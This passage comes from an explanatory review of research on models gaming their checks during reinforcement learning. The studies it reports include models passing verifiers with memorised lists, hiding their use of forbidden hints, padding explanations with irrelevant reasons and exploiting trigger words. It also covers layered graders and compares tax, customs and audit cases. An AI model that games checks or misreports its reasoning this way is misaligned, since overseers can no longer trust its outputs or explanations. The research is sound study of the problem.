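Worked examples raised accuracy more than added rewards did. On eight tasks where causal importance and sufficiency had both been close to zero, Yu and colleagues first trained the model to imitate reasoning written by a stronger model, then used the ordinary answer reward. Accuracy levelled off at about 30 per cent without examples, but reached 50 to 63 per cent with larger sets of them. With 64 examples, causal importance ended at about 0.4 and sufficiency at about 0.65. The reasoning may have been useless before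 because the model couldn't reason about these tasks, and the answer reward alone didn't teach it to.

### Where do the two sides disagree?

The studies seem to contradict each other, but they measure different qualities on different tasks.

| Study | What it measures | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Whether the steps are valid | A 32-billion-parameter model before and after RLVR | Sound solutions increased on hard mathematics |
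| Mang and colleagues | Whether the steps are valid | A 4-billion-parameter model with an answer reward or a rubric reward | 38 per cent of right answers were flawed with the answer reward and 33 per cent with the rubric |
| Yu and colleagues | Whether the answer depends on the steps, and whether the steps are enough to recover it | A 3-billion-parameter model before and after RLVR on 40 tasks | Causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency on 17 |

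A reasoning step's validity doesn't show whether it affects the answer. Yu and colleagues provide an example of invalid steps determining the answer, though they don't point it out. When they trained the same model on hard mathematics problems, causal importance rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. Accuracy rose by 45 points, so both measures can improve without a 50-point gain in accuracy.

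The paper illustrates the clearer reasoning with the trained model's solution to a problem about the area between two V-shaped lines. The region is a square with diagonals of length 3, so its area is 4.5. The model describes it as a triangle with a base of 6 and a height of 1.5, which happens to have the same area, so its answer is correct even though its reasoning is wrong.

The findings on mathematics are otherwise compatible, because an answer reward can make sound reasoning more common and still leave flawed reasoning behind a third of right answers. The puzzles are harder to reconcile with Wen and colleagues' theorem, which is supposed to apply to any prompt. If a model can answer a puzzle directly, sound reasoning hardly improves its chances of being right, so α is close to β. Both average scores are then close to zero, and the answer reward does little to preserve the reasoning.

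### Can a model satisfy the check without finding the rule?

Sometimes the answer is supposed to express the reasoning. The energy agency might ask for a rule that predicts which households will save gas, such as "those with gas boilers older than 15 years". If the agency tested the rule only on households in its records, a list of the ones that saved gas would pass perfectly but be useless for predicting whether a new household will save gas.

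Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, found that models did much the same on a logic benchmark. Each task describes some trains, labels them eastbound or westbound, and asks for a general rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The usual verifier applies the rule to the trains in the task and compares the results with the labels. Instead of a general rule, some models wrote that train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is eastbound, and so on.

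Helff and colleagues detected this by giving every train and car a new name and running the same output again. A rule about red cars still works, but a list that mentions train 0 fails because no train has that name any more. The task requires a general rule, so accepting a list is a verifier error.

The table covers the hardest 250 of the benchmark's 1,000 tasks.

| Model | Tasks solved with a real rule | Lists that passed the usual check |
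|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 59 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 18 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2% | 0 |

The results don't fit a simple threshold of ability above which more capable models fake more. Writing a list takes almost no ability, and GPT-5, the strongest model, hardly ever did it. Failure to find the rule doesn't fully explain the lists either, since GPT-4.5 found about as few rules as GPT-5 nano but never submitted a list that passed. With more reasoning effort, GPT-5 mini found more real rules and also submitted more lists.

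Helff and colleagues found lists only from models trained with RLVR, but they had to presume how OpenAI trained its models, and the models they compared also differ in other ways. In a closer comparison between two open models, Olmo 3 32B produced no such lists, while Olmo 3.1 32B, which was trained with RLVR for longer, produced 13 across the whole benchmark.

Their training experiment is stronger evidence of cause. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model identically, except that one was rewarded by the usual verifier and the other by the verifier with changed names. For about 250 steps, the first copy scored about equally well on both verifiers. Its score on the usual verifier then kept climbing, while its score on the one with changed names levelled off. By step 500, the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. The second copy's two scores stayed close throughout.

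Training with the usual verifier therefore led the model to write lists. The model's ability to find real rules apparently plateaued rather than collapsed. The experiment covers one small model and one kind of puzzle, so it's uncertain how often this happens elsewhere.

Some lists were also disguised as general rules. GPT-5 once wrote that a train is eastbound if it contains one of several individually named cars, instead of naming the eastbound trains. This is faking rather than neglect, because a list in this form would be easier to mistake for a general rule.

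### What if the reward depends on how the explanation looks?

Many reward models score the whole response instead of only the answer, so they can reward a false account of how the model reached its answer. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) tested this in *Truthful or Fabricated?* by giving Llama 3.1 8B a hint and telling the model not to use it.

In one of their two tests, Ferreira and colleagues asked the model to solve an algebra problem with a "math book" in its prompt. The book contained the solution to that problem, but the instructions forbade the model to use the book's solutions. In another version, they replaced the solution with one to an unrelated problem. If accuracy dropped, the model had probably been relying on the forbidden solution.

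Accuracy was 18.1 points higher with the solution present, but the share of responses that mentioned using it was only 1.6 points higher. So the model was already using the solution without mentioning it before the researchers applied a reward model. The reward model then encouraged this by giving high scores to right answers that did not mention the solution and lower scores to those that did.

Ferreira and colleagues first used the reward model only to pick the best of several responses. Choosing from 16 responses raised accuracy from 75.2 to 93.6 per cent and lowered the share of responses that mentioned using the book from 2.7 to 1.7 per cent. The advantage from having the solution available narrowed slightly, from 18.8 to 15.0 points, so some of the extra accuracy came from the reward model picking better answers in general rather than from copying.

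The other test gives clearer evidence of growing reliance. The model chose pronouns for sentences such as one about a client who phoned a toolmaker, under instructions not to rely on stereotypes about professions. Picking the best of 16 responses raised the share of stereotyped answers from 56.7 to 72.4 per cent. The effect of naming the profession instead of writing "person" grew from 7.6 to 20.9 points. Admissions that the profession had influenced the answer also rose, but only from 23.3 to 30.3 per cent.

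Training on the reward model's preferences had similar effects. In seven of eight comparisons, the trained model relied more on the forbidden information than the original did, but did not admit to using it correspondingly more often.

A false explanation can be coherent, so reading the text more closely would not solve this. Ferreira and colleagues instead added to the reward model's input whether the answer changed when they removed the forbidden information. This reduced misleading explanations in both tests, but it works only if someone knows in advance which information the model should not use.

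## Does an added check make faking costlier or move it elsewhere?

An added check makes faking harder overall only if it covers whatever is currently easiest to fake. In one experiment, training with a partial check of a model's reasons made them worse, while training with a full check made them better. More accurate judges have mostly reduced gaming without pushing it elsewhere, but they haven't stopped damage to qualities that the criteria leave out.

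### An example with three costs

Suppose the gas report needs apt citations, a valid derivation and a maintainable script, and that each takes 10 units of effort to supply honestly. A system of capability 1 needs more than 10 units to fake any one of them, and a system of capability c needs 1/c as much effort as that system. These numbers are invented for illustration.

| Quality | Effort to fake at c = 1 | Faking pays above | Faking pays above, if a check doubles the effort |
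|---|---|---|---|
| Apt citations | 11 | c = 1.1 | c = 2.2 |
| Valid derivation | 13 | c = 1.3 | c = 2.6 |
| Maintainable script | 16 | c = 1.6 | c = 3.2 |

Faking becomes worthwhile above c = 1.1, where the citations take less than 10 units of effort to fake. If the analyst adds a check that doubles the effort of faking citations, that threshold rises to 1.3 and the system fakes the derivation first. Checking maintainability instead would leave the threshold at 1.1, because it would not make the citations harder to fake. The citation check also loses its effect as c rises, and above c = 2.2 the system again fakes all three qualities.

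The citation check doesn't move the faking here, though an analyst who sees the citations improve and then discovers an invented derivation might think it did. At c = 1.5, the system was already faking the derivation before she added the check, and at c = 1.2, the check makes the whole report honest. For a check to move faking, something has to connect the qualities, such as the fixed budget that drew effort away from unchecked qualities in the earlier four-quality calculation. At c = 1.5, the lowest-effort report takes 26 units without the citation check and 28.7 with it. If the system can use only 27, it has to leave something out, so the check causes neglect.

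The example assumes that honest work takes 10 units of effort however capable the system becomes. If capability also divides honest effort by c, faking never takes less effort than honest work, since 11/c is always more than 10/c. If honest effort is instead divided by the square root of c, faking citations takes less effort than honest work above c = 1.21 rather than 1.1, and the check raises that threshold to 4.84. Nobody seems to have measured how quickly both kinds of effort fall for the same series of models, so it is unclear which case is realistic.

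### What happens when a check covers only some of the reasons?

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task in which a program can calculate exactly how good an explanation is. The task uses access-control policies that allow or block AI agents' actions, such as sending an email. The model receives a request, the policy and the decision, and explains the decision in two to four sentences.

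A request has ten features, such as the user's role and the destination of the data, which makes 124,416 possible requests. The program can try them all, so it can find every minimal set of features that determines a decision. For example, if a rule blocks emails that carry credentials to a public web address, those three facts determine the decision whatever the other seven features are, and without any one of them the decision could change.

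An explanation's true score combines precision and recall. Precision, P, is the share of the cited features that belong to some smallest set. Recall, R, is the share of a smallest set that the explanation covers, using whichever set it covers best. The score is 2PR / (P + R), with deductions for excessive length or for stating the wrong decision. One explanation in the study cited eight features when only three mattered. Its recall was 1 and its precision was 3/8, so its score was 0.55.

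Arunkumar and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-4B for 150 steps each. Every copy started with a true score of 0.731 on policies left out of training. The copies differed in the check that supplied the reward.

| Check used as the reward | What it examines | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | Whether the explanation states the right decision | 0.714 |
| Recall only | Whether the cited features cover a real reason | 0.692 |
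| Sufficiency | Whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision | 0.667 and 0.639 in two runs |
| Exact | Recall and precision together | 0.838 and 0.905 in two runs, 0.871 on average |
| Language-model judge | The same as the exact check, except that a language model identifies the cited features | 0.865 |

The sufficiency check had the widest gap between its score and true faithfulness. In its first run, the score was 0.940 at the end of training, while true faithfulness had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. The model had learned to pad its explanations, since citing more features can never make an explanation less sufficient. The safest way to pass is therefore to cite nearly every feature, and the explanation with eight features got a full score. The number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. The explanations became slightly shorter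 at the same time, so a length limit would not have caught the padding.

Padding an explanation with irrelevant features takes no understanding of the policy, and it did not raise the reward when reasons were ignored. The check rewarded only one aspect of the reasons, which encouraged the model to fake another by citing irrelevant features as causes of the decision. Recall-only training had the same effect, with the number of cited features rising from 6.1 to 7.4. With the exact check, which adds precision to recall, the model cited fewer features than at the start. One partial check on reasons therefore made things worse, but completing it produced the best result in the table.

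The comparison with the answer-only check needs some care because that condition involved almost no training. The model already knew the decision, so nearly every attempt stated it correctly and got the same reward. As a result, 137 of the 150 training steps changed nothing. The difference between 0.714 and 0.667 is also only about one and a half standard errors.

Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with different software, two models and several technical settings. In the setup closest to the original, the true score was 0.083 lower with the sufficiency check than with the exact check, and 0.019 lower with the answer-only check, which ignores the reasons. With a second random seed, the losses were 0.093 and 0.094, so the sufficiency check did about as much harm as the answer-only check.

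Other results held up better. The sufficiency check did worse than the exact check in all ten comparisons, by more than two standard errors in seven, and citations rose every time. The recall-only check caused a larger loss than the sufficiency check, at 0.122. But the sufficiency check's losses ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with about 0.218 in the original experiment. Arunkumar and colleagues tested several technical explanations for this difference and ruled out three, but the size of the effect remains unexplained.

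Arunkumar and colleagues infer that a model needs some competence before it can exploit the sufficiency check. With a weak starting version of Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, the check caused a drop of only 0.017, which is indistinguishable from zero. After longer preparatory training, the drop was 0.087. But the uncertainty ranges of the two estimates overlap, and a better-prepared Qwen model did not exploit the check noticeably more than the ordinary one.

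Encouragingly, the model trained with the language-model judge ended level with the one trained with the exact check. The judge was too generous at first, scoring explanations at 0.884 when their true average was 0.731, and Arunkumar and colleagues had informally expected the model to exploit it. But the judge usually ranked explanations correctly, and training depends mostly on the ranking. A check based on an outdated policy with one rule missing was harmless for the same reason, with final scores of 0.875 and 0.840.

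Padding also carried over to real access-control policies that the model had never seen. The padded model had a recall of 0.965 but a precision of 0.702, yet its combined score of 0.779 was the highest of six versions. Real policies often depend on one or two features, and for these the combined score penalized extra features only lightly. The six scores were too close to separate statistically, but the result shows that a model can score well overall despite this kind of damage.

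No model in the study had more than about 4 billion parameters, because an attempt with 8 billion ran out of memory. Several checks, including the judge and the recall-only check, had just one run in the original experiment. Padding may be easier for larger models, or they may identify the real reasons so reliably that padding has no benefit.

### Does a better judge push gaming into unlisted qualities?

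Mahmoud and colleagues separated judge errors from gaps in the rubric by changing one part of the evaluation at a time. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions, using either GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge or GPT-OSS-120B as a stronger one. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then assessed the answers.

To find judge errors, they gave the panel the same answers and rubric as the training judge. Among the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to mark as met, they counted those that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, the rejected share rose during training from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15 and 28 per cent and did not trend upwards.

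The judge's mistakes fell into three groups of similar size: accepting part of a requirement as the whole, crediting something the answer only implied, and accepting a related topic in place of the specific claim. For the gas report, a judge might accept "comparable households" when the criterion asked how the researchers had chosen the households.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the stronger one, but the mix of mistakes was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. If blocking some mistakes had pushed the model towards others, the mix should have shifted. Improving the judge seems to have reduced every kind of gaming, at least among the errors the panel could recognize.

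To look for omissions from the rubric, Mahmoud and colleagues asked the same panel to compare answers both with the rubric and without it. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8 per cent of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4 per cent when it did not.

| Quality | Change after training, on a scale from 1 to 7 |
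|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

About 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight went to criteria that an answer could meet by including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Less than 9 per cent went to verifying claims or penalizing unwanted content. The share of inclusion criteria that answers met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the share for the other group fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. Answers became longer and made more claims, including more false ones.

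The faking seems to have moved elsewhere, since a reward for completeness came with a fall in accuracy. But the stronger judge did not cause this shift. Overall quality fell by 0.95 points in medicine and 0.31 in science with the stronger judge, compared with 2.26 and 1.65 with the weak judge. Better checking of the listed criteria therefore reduced the decline in the unlisted qualities but did not prevent it.

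The evidence about the cause is correlational. Mahmoud and colleagues did not train a copy on rubrics with more penalties, and they did one run for each combination of subject and judge. The panel members might also all dislike long answers, which could lower their ratings of other qualities. The increase in false claims suggests that length wasn't the only problem.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar result for medical consultations, in every run and at both model sizes. The model's score rose on the criteria used in training, and the damage appeared only on criteria the researchers had held back. The trained model wrote four times as much as the original. Outside medicine, two judges preferred the trained model in dialogue and in creative or practical writing, but they disagreed in science. The same general method can therefore improve answers in one subject and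 harm them in another.

### Can developers add criteria as gaming appears?

A fixed rubric reflects what its designers thought of before training. *CARE* (2026) therefore recommends updating the criteria during training as new tricks emerge. The paper counts a response as gaming the rubric if it is much worse than a reference response with a similar score. Developers can use this test if they can judge quality without the rubric.

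DR Tulu, a research model trained to write cited answers, used such a method. Shao and colleagues argue that using one general rubric for every question lets a model exploit the judge's biases. Rubrics written for each question are more specific, but a language model that writes them without searching may miss what a good answer should contain. Shao and colleagues therefore base the rubrics on searches and revise them as DR Tulu finds new evidence or changes its behaviour. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, the method also adds negative rules against gaming detected during training.

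Suppose the gas model starts adding a list of loosely related studies to every report. A new rule could deduct points for studies that the argument never uses. That trick would then take more effort, and the model may respond by working each study into a pointless sentence. As in the cost example, the least effort needed to fake a report rises only to that of the next easiest trick. Several rounds of added checks could still make faking not worthwhile if the remaining tricks take nearly as much effort as an honest report.

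New rules can also change what the rubric rewards. A rule against unused studies might discourage the model from mentioning evidence that contradicts its conclusion. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes a safeguard against this, which revises criteria in response to the model's mistakes, using both the original cases and altered versions of them, while trying to preserve what the first rubric was meant to require. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faulty criteria before training starts, and presents this as an addition to later fixes. Early repair can keep the model from learning a trick it would later have to unlearn, but only if a person or a model can anticipate that trick.

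Another option is to make one reward depend on another. The survey describes StitchCUDA, a system that combines a rubric with a reward for code that runs correctly, so a model earns nothing for superficially meeting the rubric if its code doesn't work. This combination offers less protection for qualities that neither reward measures.

### A grader for the grader

An added check can itself be a model that learns to satisfy its reward. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) ran into this in *DeepSeekMath-V2* when they trained a model to grade mathematical proofs. (This is not the Shao who worked on DR Tulu.) The grader listed a proof's flaws and gave it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. It was rewarded for scoring close to a human expert and for using the right format.

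Nothing checked whether the flaws the grader reported were real. If an expert had scored a proof 0.5 because of a missing case, the grader could invent an algebra mistake, give the same score and receive full reward. The check covered the score but not the explanation for it, just as a check on a final answer doesn't cover its derivation.

Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second grader to read the first one's analysis. It judged whether the alleged flaws existed and whether they justified the mark. The first grader's reward became

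reward = format × closeness of the mark × quality of the analysis.

Because the terms are multiplied, an accurate mark can now earn 0 if the flaw cited to support it is invented. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the marks stayed as accurate as before. This is evidence that checking the explanations did not move the faking from the explanations to the marks.

However, the second grader supplied both the reward and the quality figures, so some of the increase could come from analyses that it marks highly but that are no better. The second grader also learned by matching expert marks, so nothing directly checked the objections it listed. The unchecked explanation has therefore moved from the first grader to the second, where it matters less because the first grader's reward depends only on the second grader's mark, not on its objections.

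Adding levels makes sense only if each is easier to check than the one below. Shao and colleagues think this is true here because confirming an alleged flaw is easier than finding one. The first grader may have to search ten pages, while the second can go straight to the line in question.

They then used the graders to train a model that writes proofs. When asked to assess its own proofs, this model had tended to call them correct even when the grader easily found mistakes. The new reward gave a weight of 0.76 to the proof and 0.24 to the model's assessment of it. A worthless proof presented as perfect scores 0, while the same proof with an accurate account of its faults scores 0.24. A perfect proof, accurately assessed, scores 1. The model therefore scores higher by admitting a fault than by hiding it, and higher still by fixing it.

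Human experts marked the final model's best proofs, so the evidence doesn't rest only on the graders. The model fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates. It used a lot of computing time, working with up to 64 candidate proofs at once and 64 assessments of each. These results show that imperfect graders, used in layers, can help a model solve difficult proof problems. To isolate the second grader's contribution, experts would have to mark proofs from an otherwise identical model trained without that grader.

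In the earlier experiments on mathematics and puzzles, rewarding sound or causally important steps also changed the reasoning but did not make all of it sound. The model writes both those steps and these proofs for someone to read. Training against checks on a model's private reasoning can hide misbehaviour without removing it.

### Why does the pattern of mistakes matter?

Two checks can have opposite effects even if they have the same error rate, which is how developers often describe a check. Gupta and Joshi call an error random if the chance of a wrong verdict depends only on whether the response is correct. An error is systematic if it depends on some other property of the response, such as its format or a keyword. A model can learn to exploit a systematic error, for example by producing the keyword, but it can't learn which responses will benefit from random errors.

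Random errors mainly weaken the training signal. If a check accepts a share ρ⁺ of wrong responses and rejects a share ρ⁻ of correct ones, the signal shrinks by a factor of

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻.

If a check wrongly accepts 20 per cent of incorrect responses and wrongly rejects 20 per cent of correct ones, J (one minus the sum of the two error rates) is 0.6. Correct responses still earn more on average, so training moves in the right direction but more slowly. If both error rates are 50 per cent, J is 0 and the verdicts carry no information about correctness.

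Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested this on short Python problems. For each group of attempts at a problem, they reversed every test result with a fixed probability, making a new random draw each time the problem came up. A Qwen model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.890 without reversals. Its average score stayed within 1 percentage point of that at reversal rates up to 20 per cent, was 2 points lower at 30 per cent, and fell substantially at 40 per cent and above.

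These are averages over a few runs and 90 test problems. At 20 per cent, the results are compatible with a loss of up to 2.9 points, so Plesner and colleagues don't claim a general safe level. They also point out that their artificial errors don't represent a check with persistent blind spots.

How errors are distributed within a group also matters. Arunkumar and colleagues gave each of the ten features in an explanation a 15 per cent chance of being misread, which corrupted about 80 per cent of explanations. True faithfulness ended at 0.678 and 0.648, well below the 0.871 from the exact check. In the replication, the same errors lowered true faithfulness by less than 0.02. Random errors can therefore reduce faithfulness substantially, even though they give the model nothing to exploit.

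Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether code would pass. With a judge of about 30 billion parameters, the trained model's best score was 0.871, compared with 0.900 when it was trained with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, its best score was 0.704 and its final score was 0.652. The small judge's ratings kept rising while true scores fell. Systematic error in the judge would produce this pattern, but the experiment had only one run per judge and does not show which mistakes, if any, the model exploited.

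In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced systematic errors into the check used to train their models. The task was to add and subtract long decimals, and with a correct check, accuracy rose from about 20 to 90 per cent. In one version, the check also accepted any answer that contained the word "Certainly". The model learned to open with that word and then mostly did the arithmetic properly. Its accuracy improved but then levelled off too low, because once every attempt earned full reward, the reward no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

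When the trigger word was "python", accuracy collapsed to nearly zero. Besides inserting the word, the model began to write Python-like code followed by an invented output, since the word usually appears in that context. Egashira and colleagues explain the difference between triggers by whether responses containing them were more or less accurate than average at the start. Rewarding a common trigger tends to make accuracy plateau if the trigger appears in more accurate responses, but can make it collapse if the trigger appears in less accurate ones. Rare triggers that appear in less accurate responses usually fade.

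An exploitable flaw therefore does less harm when the easiest way to exploit it involves honest work, so developers can't predict the damage from the initial error rate alone. In another test, the check accepted wrong answers close to the right one. A version that accepted only overestimates, or only underestimates, made fewer errors at first than one that accepted both. But it led to worse results, apparently because it pushed the model consistently in one direction.

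Wrongly rejecting good answers did less damage. Even when the check rejected every answer it identified as English, both models eventually learned the arithmetic. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo evaded the check by inserting repeated English words that confused the language detector.

Egashira and colleagues then used the correct check on some training steps and the faulty one on the rest. Using the correct check on one step in ten repaired most of the damage where accuracy had levelled off. Where accuracy had collapsed, this only slowed the decline, and preventing it required the correct check on half the steps.

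In most cases, though, the model kept the trigger word. It learned to satisfy the faulty check with "Certainly" and the correct check with sound arithmetic in the same response. The added check made the model do the work honestly but didn't remove the habit that had gamed the faulty check. An unnecessary "Certainly" does no harm, but a habit of padding explanations could survive in the same way and keep misleading readers unless the added check also tested for irrelevant reasons.

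## What happened when human institutions added checks?

When governments added checks on firms, importers and officials, losses elsewhere offset anywhere from perhaps a fifth to all of the gain. The losses were largest where people could get the same benefit in a way that wasn't checked. For example, a firm that can no longer hide revenue can save just as much tax by inventing costs.

In the tax, customs and road-building cases below, the check began on a known date or in randomly chosen places, and researchers measured both what it covered and something it left out. They could therefore compare the unchecked part with and without the check. Most of the AI evidence does not allow this comparison. Rao and colleagues, for instance, gave models a tool for testing links but did not measure whether the replacement links supported the claims.

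### When nearly all of the gain disappears

Ecuador taxes companies on profit, which is revenue minus costs. Its tax authority can estimate part of a firm's revenue from other parties' records, such as customers' purchase reports and credit card sales. In 2011 and 2012 it sent almost 8,000 email notices to firms that had reported less revenue than these records showed, asking them to file corrected returns. *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) compares the firms' returns before and after the notices. Because the notices concerned past years, firms could change only what they reported. Firms that got no notice almost never amended old returns, so the changes were very likely a response to the check.

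In two of the three rounds, the notice included the authority's estimate of the firm's revenue. Among firms that then amended their returns, 36 per cent reported exactly that figure. Firms that raised their reported revenue did so by 93 cents for every dollar of the gap between the estimate and the revenue they had first reported. In the round where the notice left out the estimate, they raised it by only 36 cents per dollar.

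But firms also reported 96 cents of extra costs for every extra dollar of revenue. Taxable profit therefore rose by 3.7 cents per dollar of the original gap ((1 − 0.96) × 0.93). On average, firms that amended reported $86,036 more revenue, $80,184 more costs and $1,851 more tax. They most often added the costs to a line called "Other Administrative Costs", which is hard for the authority to verify.

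Some of the added costs may have been genuine. A firm may understate both its revenue and its costs to look smaller and attract less attention, and Carrillo and colleagues found that 26 per cent of returns reported lower costs than other parties' records showed. It is less likely that firms honestly forgot to report part of their business. If they had, the missing part should have been about as profitable as the rest, but the two profit rates were unrelated. Also, 28 per cent of the notified firms had originally reported no revenue. Carrillo and colleagues conclude that at least some of the added costs were probably fake.

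The authority collected so little mainly because most firms ignored its notices. Only 11 to 19 per cent of notified firms amended their returns, depending on the round. If every firm in the two rounds with estimates had matched the authority's figure and changed nothing else, tax collection would have risen by $193 million. The firms that amended accounted for only about $23 million of this, and they offset most of it by reporting invented costs, so the notices brought in about $2 million.

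When Philippine customs added checks, the loss may have exceeded the gain. The government required private inspectors to examine imports from nine Asian countries before they were shipped, but exempted shipments worth less than $5,000. Importers avoided inspection by splitting large shipments or understating their value. The government lowered the limit to $2,500 in May 1990 and to $500 that November. *Can Enforcement Backfire?* (Yang, 2008) compared imports from the nine countries with imports from countries outside the inspection programme.

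Importers at first kept shipments under the limit as it was lowered. The share of goods from the nine countries in shipments valued between $500 and $2,500 rose sharply in May and fell sharply in November. Once the $500 limit was in place, the share in shipments between $500 and $5,000 had fallen by 1.7 percentage points relative to the comparison countries. Over the same period, the share sent to export processing zones rose by 2.7 points. Manufacturers in these zones paid no import duty and were exempt from the inspection rule. People Yang spoke to in the Philippines said some of the goods leaked from the zones into the domestic market.

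The shift was larger for products with high tariffs, which suggests that importers wanted to avoid the duty and not just the inconvenience of inspection. Yang estimates that over 15 months the government gained $21.9 million in duty on goods that no longer came in under the limit, but lost $33.3 million on goods that went through the zones. After inspection fees, its net loss was $36.8 million.

These totals are uncertain. Combined use of the three routes that Yang tracked, including shipments under $500, rose by 1.0 point with a standard error of 1.3, so he could not rule out that total avoidance stayed the same. Some of the shift may also have been legal, since an exporter could move its factory into a zone.

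### How can a check increase evasion?

Yang explains this with a model of an importer who chooses between two ways of smuggling. Suppose the importer would owe D in duty on all his goods and smuggles a share s of them. His profit from smuggling is

Ds − as² − F.

*F* is the fixed cost of setting up the method, and *a* measures how quickly the risk and expense grow as he smuggles more. His best choice is *s* = *D*/2*a*, which earns him *D*²/4*a* − *F*.

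The numbers in this table are invented, with D set at 100.

| Method | a | F | Share smuggled | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting shipments, before the check | 100 | 0 | 50% | 25 |
| Splitting shipments, after the check | 150 | 0 | 33% | 16.7 |
| Using an export zone | 62.5 | 20 | 80% | 20 |

Before the check, the importer splits shipments, because this earns him 25 and the zone would earn him only 20. The check reduces the profit from splitting to 16.7, so he pays to set up in the zone. He then smuggles 80 per cent of his goods instead of 50, because the zone costs little to use once he has paid the high entry cost. Without the zone, the same check would have cut his smuggling to 33 per cent.

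The model predicts that only importers with enough duty at stake will pay the fixed cost. Yang's data fit this, since goods with high tariffs or import volumes moved to the zones more, and each factor mattered less when the other was already high.

The importer has two ways to get the same payoff, and the check changes which one he prefers. His choice doesn't depend on a limited budget, whereas in the earlier calculation a fixed budget drew effort away from unchecked parts of the gas report.

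### When most of the gain survives

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) reports a randomized experiment in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to surface a road with public money. Government auditors normally visited about 4 per cent of such projects. In randomly chosen subdistricts, villages were told before construction began that auditors would certainly come. After the work, engineers dug samples from each road to estimate how much rock, sand and gravel it contained. They also surveyed suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. Missing spending was the difference between the cost the village reported and the cost they estimated.

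Missing spending averaged 27.7 per cent in villages without the guaranteed audit and 19.2 per cent in villages with it. The estimated reduction ranged from 4.8 to 9.1 percentage points, depending on the statistical method and which costs were included. Estimated missing spending fell for both materials and labour, although neither fall was statistically significant on its own. Villages hid theft by overstating quantities, and there is no sign that they began to inflate prices instead.

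The auditors examined the accounts and the construction site, but not who got the jobs. In audited villages, relatives of village officials became 8 percentage points more likely to have paid work on the road, and relatives of the project's head became 14 points more likely. On average, 30 per cent of households had such work.

Officials may have given jobs to relatives because theft had become riskier, or because they trusted relatives to build a road that would pass the audit. Olken found some support for the first explanation, though he calls the evidence "by no means definitive". Audits did not similarly affect the hiring of people with many social ties, whom officials might also have trusted. And officials' relatives tended to get the better-paid skilled jobs.

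By a rough calculation, these jobs could have cancelled at most about a fifth of the 8.5-point gain. About 30 per cent of the people surveyed were related to a village official and 6 per cent to the project's head. When Olken estimated both effects together, the increases were 6.4 and 11.5 points. That means about 2.6 more households of relatives had work on the road for every 100 households. Since 30 in every 100 had such work, relatives gained about 9 per cent of the jobs. Unskilled wages made up a fifth of road spending, so the village would have lost only about 1.7 per cent of spending even if it received no work in return for these wages. It lost much less if the relatives did ordinary work for ordinary pay.

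Olken also tested a check by the villagers themselves. In some villages, he distributed hundreds of invitations to the meetings where project officials accounted for their spending. Missing spending on labour fell by 18.7 percentage points, while missing spending on materials rose by 1.4 points. Materials made up 68 per cent of road spending and labour 20 per cent, so at face value the rise for materials offset about a quarter of the saving on labour. The estimate for materials is so imprecise that the rise could have offset none of the saving or all of it. Olken thinks villagers watched wages more closely because they stood to receive them personally, whereas everyone shared the benefit of a thicker road.

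One check can also weaken another. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in a later paper also titled *Monitoring Corruption*, built on Olken's experiment. They found that encouraging villagers to take part had a large effect on missing spending where no audit was planned, but that this effect disappeared in audited villages. They argue that villagers put less effort into monitoring when a credible audit is coming. Adding up the separate benefits of each check would therefore overstate their combined benefit.

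Cases such as Ecuador and the Philippines may also attract attention because they are dramatic. Yang notes that studies of law enforcement typically find little or no displacement of crime. He cites a study by DiNardo and Lemieux that found only a small shift from alcohol to marijuana when American states raised the drinking age.

### What happened to care that nobody reported?

Nursing homes resemble the AI cases more closely in one respect, since what goes unchecked is an aspect of the work's quality rather than a way of taking money. In 2002 the US government began publishing selected quality scores for nursing homes. Lu (2012), in *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, found that scores then improved on the published measures and worsened on the unpublished ones.

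Lu found no evidence that nursing homes cut the inputs that support good care. This fits the idea that homes had a fixed amount of attention and moved some of it from unpublished measures to published ones. But some of the improvement in published scores could be superficial, because a home can raise a score by recording residents' conditions differently or by admitting healthier people.

An average decline also doesn't show which homes got worse. If the homes that improved most on the published measures declined most on the others, the two kinds of care probably compete for attention. If well-run homes improved on both while struggling homes declined, that explanation would be less convincing, and in the better homes, improving one kind of care might even help the other.

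The net effect is harder to calculate here than in the tax or road cases because the gains and losses are in different units. An evaluator would first have to decide how much each kind of care matters to residents. The same problem arises when a script passes more tests but becomes harder to read.

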